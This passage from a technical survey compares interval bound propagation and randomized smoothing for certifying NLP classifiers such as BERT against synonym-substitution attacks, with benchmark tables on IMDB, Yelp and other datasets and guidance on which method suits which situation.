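Interval bound propagation (IBP) does not scale to BERT, which has twelve layers. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried it in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* and got no usable certificate, which they attribute to bounds that grow exponentially with depth.

Part of the problem is attention, the operation that sets how much each word influences the others in a transformer. Attention turns scores into weights that add up to 1. If there are only two words, each with a score between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. IBP then allows both weights to be 0.88 at once, although their sum would be 1.76.

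Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first verification algorithm for transformers. It bounds each value by linear functions of earlier values instead of two fixed numbers. In the small example above, linear expressions for c and d would add up to 2a, so b would cancel and the method would certify the network. Its bounds are much tighter than plain IBP's. DeepT (Bonaert and colleagues, 2021) also uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) credits this constraint and a way of limiting the number of variables with better precision and speed.

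The networks in this work are still small. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) used linear bounds on Jia and colleagues' synonym sets to train a transformer with one layer and a hidden size of 64 (BERT's is 768). *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) looks for the largest distance in embedding space within which a transformer's label stays the same. To turn that distance into a guarantee about words, a defender has to check that every combination of permitted synonyms lies within it.

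Other recent work does not cover transformers or bounds something other than the layers' values. *S-GBT* derives its certificate from limits on how much a network's gradients can vary. It also notes that ARC, a 2021 method by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni for certifying LSTMs against user-defined edits, becomes less effective as more substitutions are permitted.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) examines when IBP remains informative over texts of any length, for networks that read one token at a time and update a state. In Mamba, a recent alternative to the transformer, and minGRU, a simplified recurrent network, each number in the state is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 before new input is added. If that factor is 0.9 and a synonym can shift each input by at most 0.01, the uncertainty never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long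 the text is. IBP can fail with other updates. Xie and Alanwar give an example in which each step shrinks every state to 85% of its length but enlarges the IBP box by 20%. In their trained LSTM and GRU models, the boxes became uninformative after a few dozen tokens.

Small models have been trained so that a certificate holds for any number of repetitions of an altered passage placed before the document. On one task, the minGRU-type models kept accuracy on unaltered text above 80% in every run, while Mamba fell below 78% in two of three runs. Deterministic methods can therefore handle long contexts, but only for small models of a suitable type.

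### The comparison in SAFER

Ye and colleagues compared the certified accuracy of SAFER's random synonym substitution with that of both IBP methods from 2019 when every word was open to attack.

| Method | Network | IMDB | Amazon, 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Jia and colleagues | convolutional | 79.74% | 14.00% |
| IBP, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues | convolutional | 78.74% | 12.36% |
| SAFER | convolutional | 81.16% | 24.92% |
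| SAFER | BERT | 87.35% | not reported |

All methods were tested on the same synonym sets, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect. With the same type of network, SAFER beats the better IBP method on IMDB by only 1.4 points. Ye and colleagues tested on 1,250 reviews, so the standard error of a difference between two independent samples would be about 1.6 points. The published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of reviews out of 1,250, so they may be averages over several runs. The 11-point lead on Amazon, with 6,500 test texts, is far too large to be due to chance.

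Differences in training could matter more than the sampling error. Ye and colleagues trained the IBP networks for 60 epochs on IMDB and their own networks for 10, following the schedules recommended for each baseline. A later group raised the certified accuracy of Jia and colleagues' network on IMDB from 67.83% to 76.00% by changing the training schedule and keeping more of the vocabulary. A gain that large would have reversed the ranking on IMDB.

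The set-up is also a poor fit for the second IBP method, whose stretched shape is designed for a few swaps. Stretching it by the length of a 230-word review would make it far larger than an ordinary box, so the 78.74% probably comes from an adapted version.

The IBP figures also can't replace those in the original papers. Jia and colleagues measured their 74.2% on a different sample of reviews with a different synonym table. At test time, they also used a language model to rule out replacements that made a sentence implausible.

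SAFER's certificates hold at 99% confidence, so on average up to about 0.8 points of its certified accuracy on IMDB could be false, which is more than half of the lead. IBP has no sampling error, but its guarantee is also conditional. Xie and Alanwar point out that their certificates assume exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds. They recomputed most of them with rounding in the cautious direction.

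SAFER's clearest advantage was that it could use BERT, a model too large for the IBP methods. Its certified accuracy was 6.2 points higher with BERT than with a convolutional network.

### Results with a harder synonym table

SAFER's advantage depends on the synonym table. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with Jia and colleagues' table, smoothed BERT reached 69.20% on IMDB, just above the 68.60% of a small IBP network. On Yelp reviews, IBP led by 83.81% to 80.63%.

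A test by Jia and colleagues suggests why. If connected synonyms all shared one representation, 19,122 of 50,000 words would end up in a single group containing "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". With a group that large, SAFER's perturbation sets either overlap little or mix positive and negative words. Zhao and colleagues found that gaining robustness lowered SAFER's ordinary accuracy from 96% to 82%. An IBP box contains only a word's direct synonyms, so the network can still treat "good" and "terrible" differently even if a long chain of synonyms connects them.

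Zhao and colleagues' own method, CISS, combines the two approaches. It works as follows:

1. A small convolutional encoder turns the text into a list of numbers.
2. IBP bounds how far any combination of synonym swaps can move that list.
3. The method adds Gaussian noise to the list and has BERT classify 30,000 noisy copies.
4. The text gets a certificate if the Gaussian radius is at least as large as the IBP bound.

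IBP passes through only a few layers, and BERT improves accuracy without needing to be bounded. CISS certified 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp, well above either approach alone in that comparison.

A purely deterministic method then overtook it on IMDB. In *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) train the word embeddings to keep the boxes small. For each word, they reduce the largest distance to any synonym in every dimension and push randomly chosen other words away until they are far enough from it. In the earlier example, halving the width of the box around "good", "fine" and "nice" would narrow the score's range to between 0.4 and 1.6, so IBP would certify the same network it failed to certify before.

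The following IMDB results all use the table of Jia and colleagues.

| Method | Type | Network | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, as run by Zhao and colleagues | deterministic | convolutional | 68.60% |
| SAFER | randomized | BERT | 69.20% |
| CISS | both | BERT | 76.45% |
| IBP, retrained by Wang, Yang and colleagues | deterministic | convolutional | 76.73% |
| IBP with trained embeddings | deterministic | convolutional | 84.78% |

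The last two rows show how much of the progress came from better training. Careful tuning alone raised ordinary IBP to the level of CISS, and the new embeddings added another 8 points. The best network scored 86.10% under a genetic attack on a sample of 1,000 reviews, so its certified accuracy is again only slightly below its actual robust accuracy. Training took half an hour on one consumer graphics card.

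This comparison needs some caution because Wang, Yang and colleagues took the figures for SAFER and CISS from Zhao and colleagues' paper without rerunning the methods. The 75.25% they quote for CISS matches a quick test with 300 noisy copies, not the main result of 76.45%, although the methods rank in the same order with either figure. The Yelp results are harder to compare because the test sets may differ. Wang, Yang and colleagues report 93.66% on a version with 38,000 test reviews, whereas *UniT* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2023) cites the same source for a version with 126,670.

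*UniT* improves on earlier randomized methods. In SAFER's setting, with BERT and 5,000 copies at 99% confidence, it raised certified accuracy on IMDB from 85.36% to 89.04%. The gain comes from a training loss that keeps BERT's internal representation of a text stable when synonyms replace its words. For Gaussian noise, *UniT* drops CISS's encoder and adds the noise directly to BERT's word embeddings, which raised certified accuracy on Yelp from 88.60% to 91.24%. In *UniT*'s experiments, CISS trained properly only on datasets with more than 100,000 training texts. IMDB has 25,000, which casts some doubt on the 76.45% that Zhao and colleagues report for CISS on that dataset.

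SAFER's setting is easier than the one that uses Jia and colleagues' table, so the 89.04% does not show that smoothing has regained the lead. None of these papers tests IBP with trained embeddings on SAFER's table, or *UniT*'s synonym noise on the harder one. On current evidence, deterministic certification is ahead for tables with long chains of synonyms, and smoothed BERT has the highest published figure for tables with shorter chains.

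### Cost, access and the model in use

IBP certifies much faster than randomized smoothing. Jia and colleagues used it to certify 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, or 5 milliseconds each. A smoothed RoBERTa with 90% deletion took about 3.3 seconds per IMDB review, about 660 times as long, although the models and hardware differ. Smoothing a small network would be faster than smoothing RoBERTa but would still take thousands of runs. IBP's extra computation comes during training, when each epoch takes two to four times as long as usual.

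In deployment, a network certified with IBP classifies each text in a single run and always gives the same answer to the same text. A smoothed classifier has to take a new vote over many randomly edited copies of the text each time, so its answer can vary. For a filter that handles millions of short messages a day, these differences may be enough to favor IBP.

IBP requires the model's weights and a formula for every layer. Smoothing requires only the model's predicted labels, so it also works with commercial models that outsiders can query but not inspect. According to Ye and colleagues, IBP also can't handle networks that read characters or pieces of words. This holds for synonym swaps, because a synonym may have a different number of characters and shift everything after it, but Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used IBP to certify character-level networks against typos.

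In practice, both IBP and smoothing certify a substitute for the existing model. An ordinary network gets almost no IBP certificates (0.1% on IMDB), so the defender has to replace it with one trained against the bound. Smoothing can keep the existing model as its base classifier, though that model usually needs further training on noisy texts.

The strongest argument for smoothing is the range of edits it can cover. All the word-level IBP results in this comparison cover swaps from a fixed list. If any word could replace any other, the box that IBP propagates would have to contain the whole vocabulary, and the bounds would be useless for most networks. Smoothing by random masking needs no list, and random deletion also covers inserted and deleted words. ARC proves robustness to some other edits deterministically, but it does so for LSTMs and requires the defender to specify the edits in advance.

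### Which method fits which situation

| Situation | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed synonym list with long chains; a small network is accurate enough | IBP with trained embeddings | 84.78% certified on IMDB, against 76.45% for CISS and 69.20% for SAFER, both with BERT |
| Fixed synonym list with mostly small groups; BERT's accuracy matters | Random synonym substitution | 87.35% certified on IMDB in SAFER and 89.04% in *UniT*, against 79.74% for a small IBP network |
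| Short sentences and at most three listed swaps | Label every permitted text | At most 5,136 versions of any SST sentence, and the answer is exact |
| Keyboard typos that keep the text's length | IBP on a character-level network | 87.1% of AG News items safe against two typos, against 65.1% after ordinary training |
| Any word may replace any other | Random masking | Median radius of four words on AG News at 90% masking |
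| The attacker may also insert or delete words | Random deletion | Median radius of six edits on SpamAssassin at a 90% deletion rate |
| The model is available only through a paid interface | Smoothing, since it needs only labels | Chen and colleagues certified a detector based on GPT-4o, though only with a very low voting threshold |
| Very long texts and a small recurrent model | IBP on a minGRU-type network | Over 80% ordinary accuracy in every run, with certificates for any number of repeated passages, on one task |
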